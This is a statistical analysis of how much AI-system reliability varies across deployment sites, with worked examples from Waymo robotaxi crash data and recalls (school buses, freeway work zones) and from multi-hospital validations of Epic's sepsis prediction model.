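Someone deciding about the next warehouse needs a prediction interval, the range in which performance at a new, untested site is expected to fall. The usual 95% formula is

μ̂ ± t<sub>k−2</sub> × √(τ̂² + SE²),

where μ̂ and τ̂² are the estimates of μ and τ², SE is the standard error of μ̂, and t<sub>k−2</sub> is the 97.5% point of the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose the robot averages 90% across ten warehouses, with τ at 3 points and a standard error of 0.3 points in each. SE is then 0.95 and t is 2.31, so the interval runs from 83% to 97%. The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, from about 88% to 92%, and a vendor who quotes only that range is describing the average warehouse, which may not be the buyer's.

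More picks in the same ten warehouses would barely narrow the prediction interval, because nearly all its width comes from τ and the small number of sites. With only four warehouses, it would run from 76% to an impossible 104%. Calculating on the log-odds scale avoids such values, but the main problem is that four sites are too few to predict much about a fifth. The formula also assumes that the next site comes from the same population as the tested ones, which doesn't hold if the vendor tested only at its most cooperative customers.

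### Scores built for roads and robots

The general measures don't account for what makes a street or a hillside hard to operate in. Engineers have tried to build that knowledge into scores, but some of these scores have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

A coverage score gives the percentage of a listed set of conditions that the tests include, so it describes the tests more than the environment. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) applies such scores to more than 200,000 scenarios from a set of motorway recordings and reaches 100% under certain conditions. Even with a score of 100%, the tests may omit conditions that are missing from the list. De Gelder and colleagues also point out that a low score can be harmless if the missing scenarios don't occur in reality, such as rain inside a tunnel.

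Some coverage scores check each attribute separately. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, two tests would then be enough for 100% coverage, one with every attribute present and one with none, though nearly all the combinations would remain untested. Simulations in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggest that this gap matters, because failures rarely came from one extreme factor. In one scenario, they occurred when distances were above 150 metres, any projected collision was more than 1,400 seconds away, and speeds were modest.

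Complexity scores rate the road itself, usually as a weighted sum. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario Complexity Calculation Model of Real Road Test*, use 28 elements, including lane count, rain, nearby road users and the driver's state. A drowsy driver adds as much to the score as rain does. They scored three ten-minute drives in the Chinese city of Cangzhou at 0.577, 0.511 and 0.556. The second and third drives were on the same road in similar traffic, but the car had no position or navigation signal on the third.

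To check the score against what human drivers find complex, Sun and colleagues showed that it rose with the number of nearby objects and the car's speed, but both are among the 28 elements, so the score had to rise with them. De Gelder and colleagues report a stronger check, in which a score based on pairs of interacting vehicles agreed with drivers' own ratings. Neither check compared the scores with failures.

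Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, went further and compared a score with a system's errors. Their "competence" score for a driving scene is

coverage × (1 − complexity), with coverage = min(n, c)/n.

Here c is how often the training data contain the same combination of nine patterns, such as approaching a crossing or entering a roundabout, and n is the number of examples the developer considers enough. A route-planning network trained on data from Singapore was tested in Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, but correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounted for roughly 1% of the variation. The errors were distances from the recorded path, not crashes.

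*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* (Smart, Stetson and Jesudesan, 2021) proposes treating the risk of an operating domain as the sum of the risks of its component scenarios. In the notation used so far, this could be written as Σp<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>, where h<sub>i</sub> is the average harm per failure. This risk-weighted score is the only one here that gives enough weight to conditions that are rare but dangerous. However, it needs a failure rate for every condition, and the paper's abstract mentions no comparison with recorded failures.

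Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, show why mileage alone is no substitute for measuring diversity. If a car drives one mile safely through midtown Manhattan, the standard calculation allows a rate of up to 0.9 fatalities per mile at 90% confidence, whether the streets were crowded at 6 p.m. or empty at 3 a.m. They propose instead to map the situations in which the car has stayed safe, such as combinations of speeds and gaps, and to estimate the probability that it will leave them.

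Robot researchers can check scores against failures more easily, because a simulated robot can crash thousands of times without damage. The simplest score is obstacle density, the area that obstacles occupy divided by the total area. *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared density with the success of several planners on 540 simulated maps with moving obstacles. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.50, where 1 would mean that density put the maps in exactly the right order. Density ignores speed, and among maps with equally fast obstacles the correlation rose to between 0.76 and 0.79.

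A score called survivability did much better, at 0.93. It is the average time before an obstacle hits a stationary robot, taken over a grid of positions. The simulator had no errors in perception or control, so the result covers only planning.

Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, tested a difficulty score for obstacle courses on a physical robot. They used 3,000 simulated runs to train a model that predicts travel time, with a 30-second penalty for failing to arrive, from five features of the course, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and how winding the path is. In 50 physical runs among cardboard boxes, courses with a higher predicted difficulty took longer. The increase was steeper for one planning program than for the other (slopes of 1.17 and 0.74), so the same courses were not equally hard for both programs.

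The meaning of a terrain score depends even more on the system, because roughness affects a vehicle much less if it can go around the bad parts. In *Multifractal Terrain Generation for Evaluating Autonomous Off-Road Ground Vehicles*, Majhor and Bos (2025) controlled roughness through the fractal dimension, which ranges from 2 for a smooth surface to 3 for an extremely jagged one. A simulated vehicle drove straight lines across 60 terrains. Its median success rate fell by 22.5% as the dimension rose from 2.3 to 2.45, and by another 25% at 2.6. In *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (2025), a planner chose the route instead, and rougher ground lowered the success rate by only 0.01 to 0.02 in 30,000 simulated runs.

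*Verti-Bench* (2025) compares ten off-road systems on the same 1,000 simulated tasks. Success generally fell with steeper ground, softer surfaces and more obstacles, but overall success ranged from 10% to 58% across systems. In a small physical test, one system completed all five runs on both an easy and a hard course, while another completed all five on the easy course but only three on the hard one.

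Other terrain research measures terrain by how the robot physically responds to it. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) uses 14.7 km of driving on surfaces from asphalt to ice to estimate how uncertain a robot's response to a command is. *PIVOT* (2026) finds that a camera-based terrain score correlates positively with the physical difficulty that a robot's sensors recorded. Such measurements are better evidence than opinion, but a robot can have a rough ride without failing.

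### Choosing a measure

| Data at hand | Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of each condition at one site | Effective number, plus the count and combined share of rare conditions | How evenly exposure is spread | Difficulty; conditions not on the list |
| A few numerical inputs from two sites | Wasserstein distance | The size of a difference, in the input's own unit | Changed meaning; small but dangerous groups |
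| Many numerical inputs from two sites | MMD | Differences that the chosen kernel reflects | The same, plus anything the kernel blurs |
| Images, video or full records from two sites | Classifier | Differences that a model can learn | Whether the differences matter |
| Results with known answers from several sites, preferably ten or more | τ and the prediction interval | Real variation in performance | Its cause; sites unlike those tested |
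| A list of conditions and a test log | Coverage | Gaps in testing | Untested combinations, unless listed |
| Exposure, failure rate and harm for each condition | Risk-weighted sum | The conditions that contribute most harm | Conditions without a measured rate |
| A map of obstacles or terrain | Survivability or roughness | Likely difficulty for one type of robot | Perception errors; how other systems would cope |

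Diversity scores from different sectors have no common unit. A Wasserstein distance may be in years or metres, obstacle density is the fraction of the floor that obstacles cover, and an effective number depends on how someone divided the conditions into categories. A hospital with 40 effective conditions can't be called five times as diverse as a harbour with 8, because nobody can say whether "elderly patient with kidney disease" is as fine a category as "fog".

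Scores that run from 0 to 1 are also hard to compare, because many are scaled to the most extreme case in their own data. Sun and colleagues divide a car's speed by its highest speed on the same drive, so a car moving steadily at 20 km/h gets the same speed score as one moving steadily at 120 km/h.

Failure rates offer a common scale across sectors. Let τ be the standard deviation between sites in the natural logarithm of the failure rate. If τ is 0.4, a site one standard deviation worse than average has about 1.5 times the typical failure rate, whether the system steers a ship or picks fruit. But τ is calculated from the failures themselves, and testing the hypothesis requires scoring diversity before looking at them. A fair test therefore has to compare sites within one sector, using an input-based score fixed in advance. Ranking whole sectors by diversity still depends on judgement.

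## The record in driving: city streets and freeways

At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still carrying passengers on city streets but had withdrawn its service from freeways across the country. The same cars had worked on both, which allows a comparison within one sector. If diversity is what makes reliability claims fail, the worst failures should be on city streets, which have pedestrians, cyclists, junctions and oncoming traffic, while freeways have very few of these.

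### Fewer crashes overall

On city streets, the overall claim has held up well. Based on Waymo's figures to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over their 271 million miles. They had about 180, a difference too large to be due to chance.

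*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reviews several other comparisons that reached similar conclusions ("ADS" stands for automated driving system). Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, reported in 2024 that its driverless cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found that, of eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used liability insurance claims instead of crash reports and also found substantial reductions.

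The most useful check is by Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Even this study relies on Waymo for its mileage figures.

Empty cars make the injury figures in particular less reliable. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has no occupant to injure. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among the driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That 42% concerns how often a crash causes an injury, so it can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82%. But because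 of the empty cars, the 68% figure, which counts crashes whether or not they hurt anyone, is safer to rely on.

### Matching the benchmark to the driving

A human benchmark is fair only if it describes people driving on the same mix of roads as the self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers in a county have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet drives 70% of its miles in the centre and has 3 crashes per million miles. Human drivers with the fleet's mix of roads would have 4.8, so the fleet's crash rate is about 38% lower than theirs, even though it is slightly higher than the county average. Here the problem of shifted shares distorts the benchmark rather than the system's own rate.

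Matching by area has limits, because an operator also chooses the conditions in which its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. (A software recall is a formal report of a defect, and the cars are usually fixed without going to a garage.) The restriction was sensible, but people still drive on those roads in heavy rain, and their crashes stay in the human benchmark. The more often an operator keeps its fleet off the road in bad conditions, the more the comparison favours the fleet.

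The threshold for counting a crash must also match. NHTSA requires robotaxi operators to report crashes far too minor for most people to call the police. Jang judged that only 26% of the 2,450 crashes in the federal files were clearly or possibly serious enough for a police report. Comparing the raw count with police data on human drivers would therefore make robotaxis look about four times worse than they are.

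### How driverless crashes differ from human ones

Jang compared the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers had, which does not require mileage data. The human crashes came from a national sample of police reports that was available only up to 2024. This limit left 828 crashes of automated vehicles, of which 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on whether cars with a remote operator count as driverless. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes into the federal government's categories, based on the operators' written accounts.

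Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human drivers' share, depending on the definitions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human drivers' share.

Driverless cars were also much less likely to be the one that ran into the vehicle ahead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that one struck them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. In several other types of crash, they were often standing still when the collision happened:

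| Type of crash | Driverless car stationary at impact | Human-driven car stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at a junction | 20% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| Turning into another vehicle's path | 42% | 5% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

This pattern suggests that the software has largely removed some familiar human errors, and that many of the remaining crashes begin with someone else's mistake. The rear-end result could also mean that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause drivers behind to hit them, in which case the ratio would make them look safer than they are. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary, but that is an indirect test.

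The result for single-vehicle crashes is firmer than the one for turning crashes. Where Jang could check the language model against other fields in the federal files, the model had put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so the true share is probably even lower. Jang could not check turning crashes this way, and instead counted every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn to get an upper bound on their share. This upper bound was 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but it rose to 1.24 times when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the driverless cars' surroundings. The reweighted figure does not rule out an equal share, so the choice of benchmark can determine whether a difference is detectable.

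Studies of this kind can't give a rate, and a good average can still hide poor performance in some conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 accidents of automated vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as frequent in turns. The data include both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that a person supervises, so the figures are not estimates for robotaxis, but they are a good reason to ask an operator for its crash rate by time of day.

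Nearly all the driverless evidence comes from Waymo, which had 455 of the 456 driverless crashes under Jang's stricter definition. The looser definition adds cars with a remote operator, which raises the number of crashes from other companies from 1 to 121. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, filed its driverless trips this way. Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio is 14 strikes per 100, close to the overall figure, but the margin of error runs from 0 to 45.

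Few other operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo is the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit in the state, and Cruise lost its permit. Companies with permits drove a combined 4.2 million miles in driverless tests in California in the year to November 2025. By the calculation used for Waymo's Atlanta figure, average human drivers would have a 41% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the driverless cars were safer.

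### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which requires other traffic to wait. A driverless Waymo car came from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news media and opened an investigation in October. In its notice of the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

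The cause was a conflict between two rules. Waymo's cars are supposed to wait for a stopped school bus and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software could now classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

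A software update, rather than any change in the streets, had raised the failure rate in one condition. A crash rate that pools several versions of the software could not have revealed the increase. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

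Those citations came within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove some 14 million miles. That is less than one citation per million miles, but the failure can happen only when a car meets a stopped school bus. If that happens once every 50,000 miles, the fleet had about 280 such encounters, and about 1 in 23 led to a citation. If it happens once every 5,000 miles, about 1 in 230 did. Waymo's filing does not give the number of encounters, and police do not see every offence, so the failure rate around stopped school buses remains unknown.

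The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026). A developer can fix one cause of failure and still have a car that fails in the same condition. This failure seems to have had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed, since the car at first remained stopped.

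On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the software update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

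That most of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fleet drove much further after the update than before it. The fault was active for about nine weeks before the update, or roughly 18 million miles. From the update to the end of June 2026, the fleet drove roughly 135 million miles. If NHTSA's count covered that whole period and the failure rate had not changed, about 88% of the incidents would have come after the update. "Most" could mean 60%, in which case the rate per mile fell by about four-fifths, or 95%, in which case it rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Publicity may also have led people to report more incidents, and school holidays reduce the number of buses on the road. The published facts show that cars kept passing stopped buses after the update, but not whether they did so less often.

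### Freeway work zones

Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

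NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could act together. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and they sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, where a normally correct rule also overrode one that mattered more at that moment. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures, and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

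On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a "traffic break", in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

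California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses robotaxis in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a DMV spokesperson called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The spokesperson added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed incidents in May. Waymo then paused its freeway service in the other states too.

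Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy for that problem. The other concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then its view of the officer was briefly blocked. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

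Press reports differ on how many vehicles these recalls covered. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, both give 4,488. Hale cites the federal filing and counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure matches the June recall and may have been copied from it.

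### Why the simpler road was harder to keep open

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts are puzzled because freeways were supposed to be the easiest roads for these cars. Part of the explanation is that a road can be uniform almost all the time and still contain a dangerous exception. If closures make up 0.1% of freeway miles and everything else counts as one condition, the effective number of conditions is 1.008. It would be 1 if closures never happened, and the difference is too small to alert anyone to the condition that led to the ban.

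Mistakes can also be more dangerous on freeways. A robotaxi that cannot determine how to proceed on a city street can usually stop, and the worst result may be a blocked lane. On a freeway, stopping in a lane is dangerous, and a car that wrongly continues into a work zone may be travelling at speed towards people on foot. A regulator may therefore reasonably tolerate fewer failures on freeways.

The withdrawal does not prove that the cars failed more often on freeways than on streets. None of the filings gives the number of freeway miles or the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so there is no claimed freeway rate to compare with an observed one, and the gap that the hypothesis concerns cannot be calculated. Although the case is not a measured exception to the hypothesis, it counts against the simple idea that a system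 can safely be trusted on a uniform road.

It does not fit the rival explanation neatly either. Freeways are more controlled than streets, since authorities limit who may enter and decide when to close a lane, but here that control created the condition the cars could not handle. Such control helps a robotaxi only if it receives the authorities' decisions in a form it can use. The Phoenix closures were planned, so an accurate list of them could have kept the cars away even if the cars got no better at recognising cones. But no list would have warned the car on Interstate 280 about a traffic break that police had just started.

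The 13 entries described in the June recall happened on only three days, because one closure can affect every car on the same route. They are closer to three independent observations than to 13, and a model that treats them all as independent would give far too narrow a margin of error. For the same reason, a hundred test drives through one work zone provide much less evidence than one drive through each of a hundred work zones.

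The bus and work-zone failures also bear on the dispute over how far fixes generalise. In both cases Waymo found causes, changed the software and updated the fleet, but cars later failed again in the same broad condition. Two cases can't settle the dispute, especially without figures for how often the cars met these conditions, but they give a buyer enough reason to ask for new test results after a fix instead of assuming it worked.

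### Breaking rules and causing injuries

| Condition | Vehicles recalled | Known events | Collisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | None | Update in November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| Flooded, faster road | 3,791 | 1 | Not stated | Cars kept away; final remedy in development as of May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | 13 | Not stated | Update in June 2026; similar events in November |
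| Closed freeway lane | 4,488 (press figure) | 11 (press figure) | None | In development |
| Traffic directed by hand | 4,488 (press figure) | Not stated | 1 | Update in November 2026 |

In most of the events in the table, a car broke a rule or entered a forbidden place without hurting anyone, so these events barely affect a crash rate. If one in every thousand illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, the 12 cited passes would add 0.012 expected injuries. Waymo's average rate implies about 9 injury crashes of all kinds over the same seven weeks, so the fault would have raised the total by about 0.1%, too little for any statistical test to detect. Waymo's claim that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do can therefore be true even if the regulators are right that the cars are unacceptable in a particular condition.

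People break these rules too. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. A comparison with human offence rates would be useful, but it would not show that a faulty update can give thousands of cars the same tendency within weeks, whereas a driver who ignores a stop arm makes an individual mistake. One correction can also reach the whole fleet just as quickly.

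Injuries can also happen without an obvious breach of a rule. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. This crash counts in Waymo's injury rate, but the Atlanta incident, in which a car drove around a school bus, does not. To judge both kinds of failure, an assessor needs the operator's claims about injuries per million miles and about violations per encounter with each condition where a mistake could be serious, such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane.

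## The record in hospitals

Nearly all the evidence on driverless cars comes from one company in a few cities, too few to show how much performance varies between sites. Evidence from hospitals shows that variation better because hundreds of them run the same software. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into the patient-record system of the American company Epic. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers a warning to staff.

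### Version 1 fell short of its claim

Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 11 independent results covering 922,754 patients and found a combined AUROC of 0.65. The 11 results ranged from 0.54, which is close to guessing, to 0.72, which is still below Epic's reported range.

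I² was 99.7%, but it is a poor measure of how much the hospitals differed because each result covers more than 33,000 patients. A prediction interval from the 11 results runs from about 0.5 to 0.78. A hospital installing version 1 could therefore have expected performance anywhere from no better than guessing to the low end of Epic's claim.

An AUROC also yields a failure rate, because 1 minus the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the healthy patient above the sick one. Dividing the observed share by the claimed share gives the gap between observed and claimed reliability. Patel and colleagues collected the figures for five of Epic's tools:

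| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Pooled independent AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

All five tools are used in health care, so the diversity of that setting cannot by itself explain why one claim held and another was wrong by a factor of two. The patients studied explain part of the difference. The AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.73 in the two end-of-life studies that covered only people with cancer, and 0.82 in the third, which covered older adults in general.

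Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network to find out why the sepsis model's results were uneven. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is probably because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

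Nine hospitals is a small sample for this kind of conclusion, and the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC depends heavily on two of them. It is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but −0.21 without the two, which had sepsis rates of about 12% and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56.

### Version 2 improved everywhere and still varied

In 2022 Epic replaced the original formula with version 2, a set of decision trees that each hospital can retrain on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. All four had fine-tuned the model on local data before switching it on.

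| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

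Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of version 2, so this time the claim was about right on average. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and scored lower than version 2 at every site, so the improvement came from the model and not from easier patients.

The alert thresholds varied far more than the AUROCs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's, but its staff would also receive many more false alarms. Patients with a score of 30 at two hospitals can have quite different risks of sepsis, and the score does not mean a 30% risk at either.

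The AUROC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients within a site. If one hospital's scores all came out 20 points higher than another's, both hospitals could have the same AUROC, but no single threshold would suit them. A hospital therefore can't choose its alert threshold from a vendor's AUROC alone.

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to develop sepsis. Michigan's value was 0.13, so staff there would see nearly seven false alarms for every correct one, compared with about three in Oregon. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, and the model still separated patients as well as it does now, MetroHealth's predictive value would rise from 0.20 to about 0.5.

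These differences remained after each site had fine-tuned the model, so local tuning does not make sites interchangeable. The tuning may still have helped, but Wong and colleagues had no untuned version to compare against.

### What a fifth health system could expect

A fifth health system considering version 2 needs a prediction interval. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)) for an AUROC of a, to keep the result between 0 and 1. The four AUROCs become 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44, with a mean of 1.97 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Each site's own chance error is tiny, so 0.42 can serve as the between-site standard deviation, τ. The 95% interval is

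1.97 ± 3.18 × √(0.42² + 0.42²/4),

or about 0.5 to 3.5 in log-odds. Converted back, the fifth site's AUROC could fall anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.97. The low end is as poor as version 1 was at Michigan, and the high end would be excellent.

The multiplier 3.18 comes from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sites, which is appropriate when each site's result is precise. The more cautious convention is to subtract two from the number of sites instead of one, which gives a multiplier of 4.30 and an interval from about 0.49 to 0.98.

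Both intervals assume that the log-odds follow a bell curve across health systems, and that the fifth system resembles the other four. Those four were large organisations that had tuned the model, and their data came from the months just after launch. A small rural hospital that installs the model without tuning it does not resemble them.

Four sites are also too few to estimate τ precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 1.58, so the true spread between health systems could be from just over half the estimate to nearly four times the estimate.

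Results from two other health systems provide a rough check. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.89 for a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system. Both results fall near the middle of the interval, and adding them narrows it to about 0.74 to 0.95. The six-system figure mixes tuned and untuned models and slightly different methods, but it shows how much results from even two more sites can narrow a buyer's estimate.

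The range is even wider for a buyer who has not yet chosen a model. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of various sepsis models. The average AUROC was 0.913, but the prediction interval ran from 0.660 to 0.983.

### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation comes from the mix of patients. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at one Spanish hospital, where a different model scored 0.975 in the emergency department and 0.857 in critical care. Two hospitals with the same kinds of ward in different proportions can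 therefore get different results from the same model, which is the problem of shifted shares.

The AUROC also depends on which patients are counted. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most people who go home are clearly not septic, so including them adds many easy comparisons. In Wong and colleagues' study, the two systems with the highest AUROCs also had median stays of about five hours, compared with 22 and 30 hours at the other two. Some of their advantage probably comes from having more brief, low-risk visits.

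Results also vary because hospitals differ in how quickly they run a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Epic advises that version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had one. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, but only 10% at Emory. If the excluded patients count as missed, the threshold that "catches 60% of cases" at Michigan catches about 42%, and the corresponding figure at Emory is 54%.

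Local practice affects the model when it uses doctors' decisions as inputs. Version 1 used antibiotic orders, which often mean that a doctor already suspects infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of 77,000 adults in which the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then a warning has little value. A model that uses antibiotic orders would also behave differently in a hospital where doctors prescribe antibiotics more freely.

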